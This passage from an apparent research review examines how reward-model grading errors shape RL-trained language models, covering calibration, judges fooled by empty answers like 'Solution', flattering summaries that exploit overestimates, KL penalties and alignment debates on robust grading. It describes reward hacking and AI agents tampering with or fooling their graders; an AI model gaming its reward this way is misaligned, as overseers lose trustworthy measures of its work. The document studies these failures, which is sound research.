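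On harder problems the error went the other way. In a second run, on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, the grader gave answers an average probability of 28% of being correct, but only 17% were. The four-model answers had covered problems of mixed difficulty, and the adjustment did not carry over to a set in which five out of six answers were wrong. The grader was also overconfident about computer code. Before any adjustment, code that it gave a probability above 90% was correct only 74% of the time, compared with 87% for mathematics. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model reading code without running it can't spot every unusual case in which the code fails.

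These results come from a company testing its own grader, with one training run per reward, but they still complicate the earlier finding about prompts. Translating a prompt doesn't change how hard the task is, but the policy is right less often on harder prompts, and a grader calibrated on easier problems can overestimate the policy's accuracy.

### Signs that an output is outside the data

Developers often don't have access to a reward model's training data, so LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from its scores. For a comparison with scores r₀ and r₁, they computed

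S = −log(exp(r₀) + exp(r₁))

and treated a high value as a sign of unfamiliarity. Given one ordinary comparison and one with translated responses, the method gave the translated one the higher value 73% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. When they set the threshold to classify 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified 71% of the other. The formula has a more basic weakness for checking rewards, because S is high only when both scores are low. The flattering summary gets the top score, so the method would treat it as familiar.

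Distance from the training data can mislead too. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) measures how far a response is from the average training example in a reward model's internal representation, and how much several reward models disagree about the response. The two measures gave exactly opposite rankings of policies trained with different strengths of KL penalty. Responses from the most heavily penalised policies were closest to the average training example, but the reward models disagreed about them most. An output can be close to the average of a dataset without resembling any example in it, which is one reason not to rely on this distance alone.

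*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* advises developers to monitor training by tracking the distribution of scores, the disagreement between graders, and outputs with unusually high rewards but little support from independent checks. The last is the most likely to catch the flattering summary, if the independent check can detect invented detail.

### Empty and nonsensical answers with high scores

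Some graders give high scores to answers with no content. We know that a policy can reach such an answer if the policy produced it in training, but not if someone found it by searching.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem during an ordinary training run. The grader was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model that compared each answer with a reference solution and replied yes or no. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the grader kept marking as correct. Many ordinary answers begin with phrases like these, so the policy probably had to learn little more than to stop early.

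The researchers then tested ten empty answers on a range of graders. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the single word "Solution" between 69% and 91% of the time, depending on the set of questions. A standard accuracy test would not have revealed this error, because the same grader agreed closely with human judges on ordinary answers, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Other graders made the same mistake at very different rates. Averaged over all ten answers and five sets of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted the answers 81% of the time, GPT-4o 15% and OpenAI's o1 6%. A smaller grader from earlier work, trained on 160,000 answers labeled by Qwen2.5-72B, accepted them only 1% of the time.

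For most of these results, the evidence that a policy can reach the output is weaker. The policy in the original run produced the English phrases while training against one particular grader. The researchers added a blank space, punctuation marks and translations of "Solution" themselves, and found further phrases by searching for text similar to the ones they already had. A blank space got a yes from Claude 4 on 58% of one set of mathematics problems, but no policy in the study trained against Claude 4. One of the further phrases, "mental process", got a yes from GPT-4o 16% of the time on a set of school mathematics problems.

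A policy may be able to produce an answer that a researcher typed in by hand. An answer consisting of a single colon takes only two tokens, the colon and the end-of-answer marker, so its probability could be small without being negligible. Developers can compute that probability directly by teacher forcing. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes a training run in which a policy ended up returning empty answers, and the grader gave them full reward. By contrast, no feasible amount of sampling would have produced the text that Kwa and colleagues found by searching a reward model.

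### Labels on outputs the policy never produces

Developers can also pay for labels on outputs that the policy cannot reach, such as the expert-written summaries that make up 10% of the grader's data in the example.

Labels like these can make a grader look better than it is. Suppose its average error is 0.04 on the kinds of output the policy produces, and C is 5, so the bound on the error under the policy is 0.2. The developers then add an equal number of expert-written examples, all of which the grader scores perfectly. The average error on the whole dataset falls to 0.02, but every other kind of output now has half its former share of the data, so C rises to 10 and the bound stays at 0.2.

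Methods for choosing which comparisons to label don't automatically avoid this waste. In the approach that Liu and colleagues describe, a simple reward model multiplies each measured feature of an output by a weight and adds up the results. The value of a comparison for estimating those weights is

p(1 − p) · Δφ Δφᵀ

where p is the predicted probability that people prefer the first output, and Δφ is the list of differences between the two outputs' features. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even split but less than 0.05 when 95% of people would agree, so the method favours comparisons that are hard to call between outputs that differ a great deal. The formula doesn't include the policy's probability of producing either output. If the candidates include two very different expert-written summaries, the method could spend many labels on them.

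Such labels are sometimes useful, because expert-written summaries may share features with summaries that the policy does write, and the grader can then learn something from them. Developers can also bring the policy closer to the data by first training it to imitate the preferred answers, or they can keep the prompts and replace the answers with the model's own. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) tries both approaches for each training algorithm it compares, because the algorithms' performance depends on how much the model's answers differ from those in its training data.

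Labelling random outputs from the policy avoids wasting labels on expert-written summaries but uses most of them on adequate ones. A thousand labels would cover about 899 adequate summaries, 100 excellent ones and one flattering one. Sampling is usually much cheaper than human labelling, so developers could draw 100,000 summaries, including about 100 flattering ones, and then choose which to label. The policy would have written every candidate, but the expected number in the unfamiliar format is only one, so the sample has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none.

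## Deciding which grading errors change the trained policy

A grader will score some outputs wrongly however well developers choose their labels. Developers who can fix only a few of these errors need to know which fixes would change the trained policy. The size of an error is a poor guide to this. In the summary example, the grader's largest error is on the gibberish, but correcting it would make no practical difference to the policy.

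In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) work out how individual grading errors affect policy-gradient training. They call an error harmful if it lowers the true reward or slows its rise, benign if it has almost no effect, and beneficial if it makes the true reward rise faster than it would with perfect scores.

### How far one score can move the policy

Their analysis uses a much simpler policy than a language model. It has a single prompt and chooses among a finite list of whole outputs. Each output y has a fixed list of numbers φ(y), its feature vector. The policy multiplies each feature by a trainable weight and adds the results to get the logit of y. It then applies the softmax function across whole outputs instead of tokens. The analysis also assumes exact gradients, so every output contributes to every update, as if each batch were infinitely large.

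The advantage A(y) of an output is its score minus the policy's current average score. Shang and colleagues show that the logit of y changes at the rate

π(y) · A(y) · ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

where the sum runs over all the other outputs z. The first term is the effect of y's own score. The sum is the effect of everyone else's, and it depends on the overlap ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ between the feature vectors, which is positive for similar outputs, zero for unrelated ones and negative for opposed ones.

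Suppose for now that the six kinds of summary have no features in common and that each feature vector has length 1. The rate is then just π(y) · A(y). The base policy's average score is 0.54, which gives these values at the start of training:

| Summary | Base probability | Advantage | Rate of change of its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adequate | 0.899 | −0.04 | −0.036 |
| 2. Excellent | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.036 |
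| 3. Long and flattering | 10⁻³ | 0.46 | 0.00046 |
| 4. Excellent, unfamiliar format | 10⁻⁵ | −0.24 | −2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5. High-scoring gibberish | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.46 | 5 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 6. Expert-written | 10⁻¹² | 0.36 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |

The flattering summary has a larger advantage than the excellent one, but its logit rises almost 80 times more slowly because the policy rarely writes it. The gibberish has the same advantage as the flattering summary but practically no influence, even though exact gradients include it in every update. Sampling is therefore only part of the reason improbable outputs matter so little, since the softmax function would scale down their contributions anyway.

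### Errors on improbable outputs

Shang and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Suppose the grader is wrong only on some set of outputs. Let Δ be its largest error on that set, B the length of the longest feature vector, and T the training time, which for plain gradient ascent is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. If the base policy's probability of producing anything in the set is at most

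2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

then the policy trained on the grader's scores stays within ε of the policy trained on the true reward, at every point up to time T. "Within ε" means that the two policies' probabilities for any kind of output differ by at most ε. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, their average true rewards also differ by at most ε.

The 10 in the exponent is the sum of a 4 and a 6 from two parts of the proof. Scores in the analysis lie between −1 and 1, which limits how fast any logit can change, so no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(4B²T). The wrong scores therefore distort each update only slightly. A small early distortion can still make the two policies diverge, which makes their later updates differ more, and this compounding contributes at most another factor of exp(6B²T).

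With B = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the allowed probability is about 9 × 10⁻⁷ at T = 1 and 4 × 10⁻¹¹ at T = 2. Errors on outputs within these limits are guaranteed to be harmless, but errors on more probable outputs may be harmless too.

In the example, the condition is stricter than necessary. The gibberish, with probability 10⁻³⁰, satisfies it only up to about T = 6.5. If the summaries have no features in common, the excellent ones have by then risen from 10% of the policy's outputs to only about 17%. They reach 99% at about T = 150. For the guarantee to hold that long, the gibberish's probability would have to be below 10⁻⁶⁵⁰, yet at 10⁻³⁰ it still has no noticeable effect.

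The condition is even stricter for a real language model. Liu and colleagues report that LLaMA 7B, a mid-sized model, represents a prompt and response as a vector with 4,096 entries. If a typical entry were about 1 in size, B² would be about 4,000, and even at T = 0.1 the formula would allow a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁷⁸⁰. Developers can't use the formula to calculate a safe probability for their own training run, but it does support the qualitative claim that an error on a sufficiently improbable output has a negligible effect in a sufficiently short run.

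### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The best-known harmful error is giving a bad output a high score. If the bad output scores above the best one, training can move the policy towards it, which is called reward hacking. The flattering summary is an example.

A wrong score is usually benign if it is below the base policy's average score. Giving a useless summary 0.2 instead of 0 makes little difference, because training makes the summary less likely with either score. Shang and colleagues make an exception for the output with the highest true reward, which here is the summary in the unfamiliar format. Its score of 0.3 is below the average of 0.54, so training makes it less likely and the policy never learns to write it.

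Some grading errors are beneficial because correct scores can cause training to stall. Suppose the policy produces a mediocre output, one whose true reward is above the policy's average but below the maximum, much more often than the best output. A correct score makes the mediocre output more likely. Its logit rises faster than the best output's because its much higher probability outweighs its smaller advantage. Once the policy produces it almost every time, the average score is almost equal to its score, so its advantage is close to zero. The best output still has a positive advantage but has become so rare that it hardly affects the updates, and training stalls.

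A grader that wrongly gives the mediocre output a low score avoids this stall. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best output has a small base probability p, training on correct scores takes time at least on the order of p^(−14/13) to get close to the maximum true reward. Training with the low score for the mediocre output takes time at most on the order of 1/p. The difference between the two times grows without limit as p shrinks, but the ratio between the two bounds grows only tenfold when p becomes 10¹³ times smaller.

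The proof requires the bad outputs' total starting probability to be between 5% and 10% of the mediocre output's reward. In simulations, Shang and colleagues used five outputs: the best with a reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8, and three bad ones with −1. The policy started with a 50% chance of the mediocre output and a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of the best, so bad outputs were much more common than the proof allows. Training on correct scores still stalled at the mediocre output, and for longer when the best one was rarer. When the mediocre output also scored −1, the policy moved to the best one without stalling.

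By the same reasoning, mistakenly giving a common bad output a middling score can delay training, even though the score is too low for the policy to end up producing that output.

Stalling can also delay reward hacking. In the summary example, the grader scores excellent summaries at 0.9 and flattering ones at 1.0, so the excellent summaries take the role of the mediocre output. With exact gradients, no shared features and no KL penalty, excellent summaries reach 99% at about T = 150, while flattering ones fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,000. Flattering summaries then fall to roughly 1 in 50,000 before recovering, and take over only at around T = 600,000. The error eventually does harm, but a run that stopped at T = 1,000 would produce a better policy than the base policy and show no sign of the problem. Random sampling or shared features could change these times a great deal.

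Developers can rarely use a beneficial error on purpose, because they would have to know which outputs are mediocre. Tasks with several checkable requirements are an exception. Shang and colleagues added two instructions to each prompt, such as to start the response with a verb, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with two graders. One gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

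When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing grader could teach it both. When it initially followed the two about equally often, both graders tended to work well. For some pairs with one much easier instruction, though, partial credit taught both quickly and the all-or-nothing grader failed, especially when the model almost never followed both at the start.

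### Outputs that share features

Real outputs do share features. Suppose the feature vectors of the excellent and flattering summaries have an overlap of 0.5 and no other pair overlaps. The flattering summary's logit then rises at an initial rate of about 0.018 instead of 0.00046, and nearly all of that rise comes from the excellent summaries.

Correcting the flattering summary's score from 1.0 to 0.2 would barely change this initial rate. A developer who fixed the grader and then saw more flattering summaries early in training might wrongly conclude that the fix had failed. The correct score would matter more as flattering summaries became common.

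Shared features can also turn a beneficial error into a harmful one. Shang and colleagues prove three results about a mediocre output and the best output:

- If their features are opposed, the mediocre output delays training for longer than it would with unrelated features. From some starting points the policy never gets past it, even though weights exist that would make the best output almost certain.
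- If their features are similar, and certain conditions on the lengths of the feature vectors hold, raising the mediocre output also raises the best one. Correct scores then cause no serious delay.
- If their features are similar enough, a low score for the mediocre output pushes down the best output too, and the policy never reaches it.

Whether a particular wrong score helps or harms therefore depends on how the network represents the outputs, which developers usually don't know. The guarantee for improbable outputs holds for any amount of overlap, because the factor exp(4B²T) limits how much other outputs can raise the probability of wrongly scored ones. With B = 1, the gibberish would need at least T = 14 for its probability to rise from 10⁻³⁰ to one in a million, however similar it was to a successful summary.

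The other simplifications matter too. A language model's features change during training, and updates on a prompt where an output is common can also change the policy's behavior on prompts where that output is improbable. When gradients are estimated from samples, a rare output has a full-sized effect on the update in any batch where it appears.

### A test on thirteen reward models

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the preferred output the highest score. This measure counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues propose a version that ignores a wrong ranking if all the less-preferred outputs score below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to move the policy toward such outputs.

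The summary example has one error of each type. The grader wrongly scores the unfamiliar format (0.3) below the adequate summary (0.5). The new measure does not count this error because 0.5 is below the average of 0.54. The grader also wrongly scores the flattering summary (1.0) above the excellent one, and the new measure still counts that error because 1.0 is well above the average.

To test the measure, the researchers checked whether a reward model's accuracy predicted how much the true reward rose. They trained four small language models, each with 13 different reward models and three runs per pairing. The reward models scored between about 31 and 84 on RewardBench2, a standard benchmark. Training used about 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and a separate reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward.

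The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but neither predicted it well. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement, which would be 1 if both put the reward models in the same order, stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Accuracy on RewardBench2 was a much worse predictor than accuracy on the training prompts. The pattern was similar with another dataset, another stand-in for the true reward and a GPT model as the judge.

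Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to comparisons between outputs that the policy was likely to write. This did not consistently help, but the result is weak evidence against the importance of reach, because the weights barely distinguish outputs that the policy often writes from ones that it will never write. The weights use the average probability per token, to avoid penalising long outputs. If one 500-token output has a log-probability 0.1 nats per token lower than another, it is about e⁵⁰ times less likely, but its weight is only about 10% lower. All the outputs in the comparisons also came from an existing dataset, so few of them may have resembled the policy's own.

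### Overestimates and the strength of the KL penalty

Shang and colleagues' theory describes the path of training, while the penalised optimum is its end point under a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is there partly to stop the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. The formula for the optimum shows how well the penalty does this for each error.

For any two outputs a and b, the formula gives the odds

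π*(a) / π*(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

The flattering summary starts out 100 times less likely than the excellent one but scores 0.1 higher, so after training it is 0.01 · exp(0.1/β) times as likely. The two are equally likely when β is about 0.022. As β falls below that value, the flattering summary quickly becomes much more likely than the excellent one.

| β | Share of flattering summaries | Grader's average score | Average true reward | Average true reward if the grader scored flattering summaries correctly |
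|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 7% | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 0.03 | 22% | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 60% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

At β = 0.1 the error lowers true reward by about 0.01, and a developer could reasonably leave it alone. At β = 0.02 the same error makes the trained policy worse than the base policy, while the grader's average score rises to 0.96. True reward peaks at about 0.86 when β is near 0.065. A developer could not find that point from the grader's scores, because the average score keeps rising as β falls.

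Correcting the gibberish's score changes nothing in the table. At β = 0.02, the gibberish has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻²⁸ with the wrong score and even less with the right one. Even if the flattering summary's score were corrected, the gibberish would become more probable than the excellent summary only at a β below 0.0015, and only if training sampled it.

The formula also shows that developers don't have to remove the whole error. The grader scores the flattering summary 0.8 too high, but that summary takes over only because its score is 0.1 higher than the excellent summary's. Lowering its score from 1.0 to 0.9 would remove an eighth of the error and undo nearly all of the damage. The flattering summary would then never be more than about 1% as common as the excellent one, and the average true reward at β = 0.02 would be 0.89.

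Underestimates affect the policy differently. Suppose developers have corrected the flattering summary's score and are considering whether to also raise the unfamiliar format's score from 0.3 to 1.0. At β = 0.02, this correction would raise the average true reward by less than 0.002, because the format is rare in the base policy. At β = 0.01, it would raise the average from 0.90 to 0.97. If developers leave the error in place, they miss this improvement, but the policy doesn't become worse than it was.

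An underestimate of a common good output does more harm. If the grader gave excellent summaries 0.5, the same as adequate ones, training would not favor them, and the average true reward would stay at about 0.54. Even so, if a grader only ever underestimates, the average true reward is always at least as high as the average score, so developers who see the score rise to 0.8 know that the true reward is at least 0.8. A single overestimated output that the policy can reach removes this assurance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made a similar point about learned reward functions with many input dimensions, which may be open to hacking if their values are "pathologically high" along just one dimension.

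In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) argue that complex behaviour with a low score and a high true reward is much less worrying than behaviour with a high score and a low true reward, because training is unlikely to discover it. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They do worry about simple behaviour with a low score and a high true reward, because a policy might learn it early in training, leading developers to trust the grader, and then lose it as training continued to raise the score.

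### Worst cases and the set of available policies

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) argues that low average error on the training data does not guarantee low regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best true reward it could have achieved. In the summary example, the grader's average error under the base policy is only about 0.0008, but at β = 0.02 the trained policy falls about 0.42 short of what it would have achieved if the grader had scored the flattering summary correctly.

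Making the error rarer reduces the average error much more than it reduces the penalty needed to keep flattering summaries rare. If flattering summaries had a base probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the average error from them would be a thousand times smaller, but they would still overtake excellent summaries at a β of about 0.009, compared with 0.022 before. The average error is proportional to the base probability, while the required penalty depends on its logarithm.

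Skalse and colleagues ask when a grader is safe for any amount of optimization. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the average of one reward function while lowering the average of the other. If the grader and the true reward are not hackable, raising the grader's average score within the set can never lower the average true reward.

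One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A grader that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which has twice the true reward. A grader that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed plan, because switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the grader's score while lowering the true reward.

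If the robot can act at random, this second grader becomes hackable too. Cleaning the attic half of the time and doing nothing otherwise has an average score of 0.5 and an average true reward of 0.5, while cleaning only the kitchen has a score of 0 and a true reward of 1. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that when a set of policies allows small changes in every direction, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant across the set. This is because average reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and two linear functions that rank policies differently always have some direction in which one rises and the other falls.

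Restricting the set to policies that score close to the maximum, or to policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't avoid this result, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction. But if the set is finite and contains at least two policies that behave differently, then for any true reward there is some grader that varies across the set, ranks the policies differently from the true reward, and is still unhackable. The developers' own grader may not have this property.

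In the summary example, whether the grader is hackable depends on which policies are in the set. If the set contains only the base policy and the penalised optimum at β = 0.1, the grader is unhackable, because the optimum has both the higher score and the higher true reward. Adding the optimum at β = 0.02 makes the grader hackable, because moving there from β = 0.1 raises the score from 0.85 to 0.96 but lowers the true reward from 0.83 to 0.48. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a guarantee for a set of two policies, a reference policy and the policy optimal for the repaired reward function. This guarantee does not cover the policies that training passes through between the two.

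A language model can make small changes to the probabilities of many outputs, and the definition counts every reversal, however small, so almost any imperfect grader of a language model is hackable in this sense. Suppose the gibberish is the grader's only error and every policy in the set produces it with probability below 10⁻²⁰. The grader is still hackable, because a policy could write the gibberish slightly more often and become slightly worse. But no change that raises the average score could lower the true reward by more than 10⁻²⁰.

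Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and suggest counting a reversal only if the two policies' true rewards differ by more than some ε. With ε = 0.01, a grader whose only error was on the gibberish would be unhackable relative to this set. The actual grader would still be hackable relative to any set that included the penalised optima at β = 0.1 and β = 0.02.

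## Choosing how much correctness to demand

Developers who can't correct every grading error need a standard for which errors to tolerate, and alignment researchers disagree widely about how strict it should be. The strictest standard requires correct scores on every possible input. Looser ones cover only the inputs that the policy can reach, or only those that occur during training. Turner suggests that scores may matter mainly while the policy is forming its values, which he defines as learned influences on decisions, such as a tendency to go for candy when hungry.

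| Inputs the grader must score correctly | Errors to fix in the summary example | Who has proposed it, or something close |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible input | Flattering summary, unfamiliar format, gibberish | Hubinger, in an early definition; Ziegler, for training situations the AI can understand |
| Every reachable input | Flattering summary, unfamiliar format | Christiano |
| Every input that training visits | Whichever of those two the policy actually writes | The commenter on Turner's essay; Christiano, when no single decision matters much |
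| Inputs visited while values are forming | Whichever of those two it writes early on | Turner |

In 100,000 samples from the base policy, there may well be no summary in the unfamiliar format, even though the policy can reach it. Developers who want correct scores on every reachable input have to prepare the grader for that format anyway. If they only care about visited inputs, they can wait until the format appears, provided they notice when it does.

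### Where the strictest standard comes from

In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano described the two-stage strategy that Turner criticizes: the objective should capture what humans want "well enough to be getting on with", ideally exactly, and the system should pursue only that objective. A capable system of this kind would compare plans by their scores, so badly overestimating a single plan could lead the system to choose it. The objective would therefore have to be right even about plans that no human has thought of.

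Hubinger once defined an objective as outer aligned if every model that is optimal under it, given perfect optimization and unlimited data, is aligned. Unlimited data meant all the data the environment could supply, including situations that training never reaches. He later gave Turner a looser definition, which requires a model with the same goal that the reward function describes. Under this definition, the gold-coin example doesn't require a trainer who can never be fooled. Turner calls this version "pretty lax" and thinks it may be compatible with his own view. Hubinger has also written that the biggest mistake in defining the original terms was assuming that developers should start from an objective that captures what they want and aim for a model that optimizes it.

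Daniel Ziegler, another alignment researcher, wants two guarantees, according to Turner's summary of a conversation with him. Developers should be able to grade every possible training situation that the AI can understand, and the AI should make at least an adequate, non-catastrophic decision in every possible deployment situation. Only the first guarantee applies to the grader. It excludes inputs that the model is too weak to understand, so it covers more inputs as the model improves.

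Turner thinks both guarantees ask too much. He doubts that any human has ever behaved adequately in every possible situation, and says that even Gandhi would probably go on a killing spree in some situation. He wants an AI that starts with good values and avoids situations that would corrupt them.

### Turner's case against robust grading

*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* argues that no physical device can meet the strictest standard for a grader. Even if a device reliably produces high numbers when the AI does what people want, an AI that can affect the world could get still higher numbers by modifying the device. Penalising the modification doesn't help if the AI is maximising its average score over a long period, because the penalty applies only until the modification succeeds. For example, if the modified device gives one extra point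 per step, the AI makes up for a one-off penalty of 1,000 points after 1,000 steps.

A grader that exists only as a mathematical function can't be modified in this way, but an AI can still search for its errors. Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. If he cares about her evaluation, he has a reason to look for behaviour that fools her. He has no such reason if he cares about working hard, since fooling himself about how hard he works would defeat his purpose.

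The damage grows with the number of options, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose a grader's errors on different plans are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-scoring of three equally good plans will score about 0.08 too high on average, and the highest-scoring of a million will score about 0.49 too high. Turner accepts the small version of this problem in everyday choices. Someone choosing between three research projects might underrate one because of a bad mood, and is unlikely to come to much harm. But he is about 90% confident that nobody will train a grader that withstands a search by the AI it grades, even if the grader is reasonably smarter than that AI.

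Turner's evidence that robust grading is unnecessary comes from people. A 1986 medical article describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode implanted in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She could control the current, found the stimulation erotic, and pressed the button so compulsively that she neglected her family and her health. The human reward system evidently misgrades this input badly, yet people still come to care about their friends and children. Turner concludes that human values didn't come from optimizing a reward that is hard to game. He counts the way people form values as roughly one bit of evidence against the two-stage strategy, which doubles the odds against it.

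The case also fits a standard based on reach. For almost all of human history nobody could stimulate their own thalamus, so the error did no harm. It became harmful for this patient when a new device brought the input within reach.

### Planners and trained policies

Much of Turner's case concerns an agent that searches for plans with high scores. He says so in a companion essay, where he excludes from his argument the ordinary practice of watching an agent and rewarding it when it touches a diamond. His arguments from the optimizer's curse and the child who tries to fool his mother are therefore arguments against building an agent that searches this way. They don't show how accurate a grader must be when it only supplies rewards for policy-gradient updates.

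For that case, Turner relies on the fact that only the scores of sampled outputs enter the training updates. He quotes Richard Ngo, who argues similarly that an objective function shapes an AI through the samples drawn from it, and that people should worry less about its extreme optima.

The two arguments support each other only if policy-gradient training produces an agent that doesn't search for high-scoring outputs. Turner has argued that it probably does, but the update formula doesn't guarantee this. A network could learn to predict its grader's scores and use them to choose outputs, since this would often earn a high reward. The grader's errors on outputs the policy had never sampled could then affect the policy's behaviour.

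Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on the companion essay, thinks that Turner compares the two kinds of agent unfairly. A capable AI selects its plans very strongly for some target, so any error in the target can be harmful. An AI that pursues a grader's scores may fool the grader, and one that pursues values instilled by training may have the wrong values. For instance, a trainer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the AI for producing them, which would teach it to make more pictures. Shah also thinks that even when an agent searches for high scores, the grader only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its errors, not perfect.

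Turner replied that values can tolerate much more error than graders can. Someone who loves candy still loves it after losing one of the many small habits that make up that love, but a search through every possible plan for the highest score will find the grader's worst overestimate. Shah agreed that losing a small habit does no great harm, but said it was the wrong comparison because he was worried about an AI that desires the wrong thing.

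Shah distinguished how a finished agent should choose its plans from how training should produce that agent. Turner's essay addresses the first. Shah argued that developers need to answer both, and that grading mistakes during training can give an agent bad values even if it never tries to fool anyone. Shah's point seems more relevant to setting a standard of correctness for training.

Shah also argued that considering only two or three plans, as realistic agents do, does not make an agent safe by itself, because it still matters where those plans came from. The calculations for best-of-N selection support him, since a small number of candidates keeps an overestimated output rare only if the policy proposing them rarely produces it.

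Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, raised a related objection. A person who wants an AI to make diamonds, a grader, and an AI that values diamonds directly each have their own understanding of "diamond". If the AI's understanding differs from the person's, it may find what the person would call a loophole but the AI would consider a clever way to make diamonds. Byrnes concluded that the conflict remains but has moved "off-stage". After talking to him, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to unclear writing and explained that he objected only to agents that optimize mainly or solely for the grader's output.

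### Errors that the agent cannot predict

Christiano's condition for reachable states is looser than perfect accuracy. Rewards can differ from human judgement as long as the agent can't predict where. For policy-gradient training, it is possible to work out why predictability matters. Let ε be the grader's error on an output, and suppose it is independent of which output the policy wrote. Its average contribution to the update is proportional to

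E[ε · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)] = E[ε] · E[∇θ log πθ(y | x)] = 0

The last expectation is zero because the probabilities of all outputs always add up to 1, so raising some means lowering others.

Suppose a grader tosses a coin for every summary and adds 0.5 to the score or subtracts 0.5 from it. Its average error is 0.5, about 600 times that of the grader in the summary example. The coin tosses would make training slower and noisier but wouldn't push the policy in any direction. The grader in the summary example almost always makes little or no error, but it overrates flattering summaries every time, so the policy can learn to write them.

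This can happen even if the policy has no beliefs about the grader. If an error correlates with an output feature that the network can represent, the updates can strengthen that feature. The condition therefore becomes harder to satisfy as networks learn to represent more features.

In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano describes a setting where correct scores on visited inputs would be enough. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. Developers can then train on the decisions that arise instead of anticipating difficult ones. When new kinds of input appear, the AI may handle them badly for a while, but retraining corrects this before the losses become large.

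The formal version compares the AI with an aligned model over T decisions. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the AI outputs y at step t and behaves in an aligned way ever after. Write yₜ for the AI's actual output and y*ₜ for the aligned model's. Having output yₜ and then behaving well from the next step on is the same as making the aligned choice at step t + 1, so Uₜ(yₜ) = Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁). The total loss therefore splits into one term per decision:

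total loss = Σ [Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)]

The goal is to keep the total loss over T decisions to the order of ρk√T, where ρ is the largest possible loss from one decision and k is the delay, in decisions, before the AI can learn from new data. Ignoring constant factors, with ρ = 1 and k = 1, this bound is 100 for 10,000 decisions and 1,000 for a million, so the bound on the average loss per decision falls from 0.01 to 0.001. With a delay of 100 decisions, the bound for 10,000 decisions is 10,000, which is the most the AI could lose by getting them all wrong. The bound is also useless if a single decision can lose everything.

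The guarantee holds for a fixed comparison model and convex losses, which have no suboptimal local minima for training to get stuck in. Neural networks have non-convex losses, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them and says he would revise this view if experiments showed otherwise.

The argument also assumes that developers can compute the utility of each decision exactly. It removes the need to grade decisions that never arise, but those that do arise must still be graded correctly. Christiano warns that a low-stakes world could go badly wrong "in a thousand tiny pieces" if humans can't understand what the AI is doing. One reader who later reviewed the post judged that existing techniques had mostly solved the low-stakes problem. That seems premature, given that the policy trained by Zhao and colleagues collapsed into empty answers because its grader accepted them. Each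 of those answers was harmless by itself, and all of them occurred during training.

### New inputs that follow from how the world works

The commenter who separated the two kinds of unfamiliar input argued for correctly scoring the inputs the policy visits, including the many that nobody anticipated. Turner asked why the reward function should have to keep tracking the intended goal on all of them. The commenter answered that there may be too many natural concepts for a rough indication to pick out the right one.

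If there were only a few natural concepts, rewards that pointed in roughly the right direction would be enough, because the network's preference for simple concepts would take it the rest of the way to "diamond". If there are very many, almost any direction leads to some natural concept, and nothing makes the one humans have in mind special. Neighbouring concepts would also make it easy for training to shift an AI's values a little at a time. The commenter compared this to someone whose political opinions gradually change with the surrounding culture, without any single step being large enough to provoke resistance.

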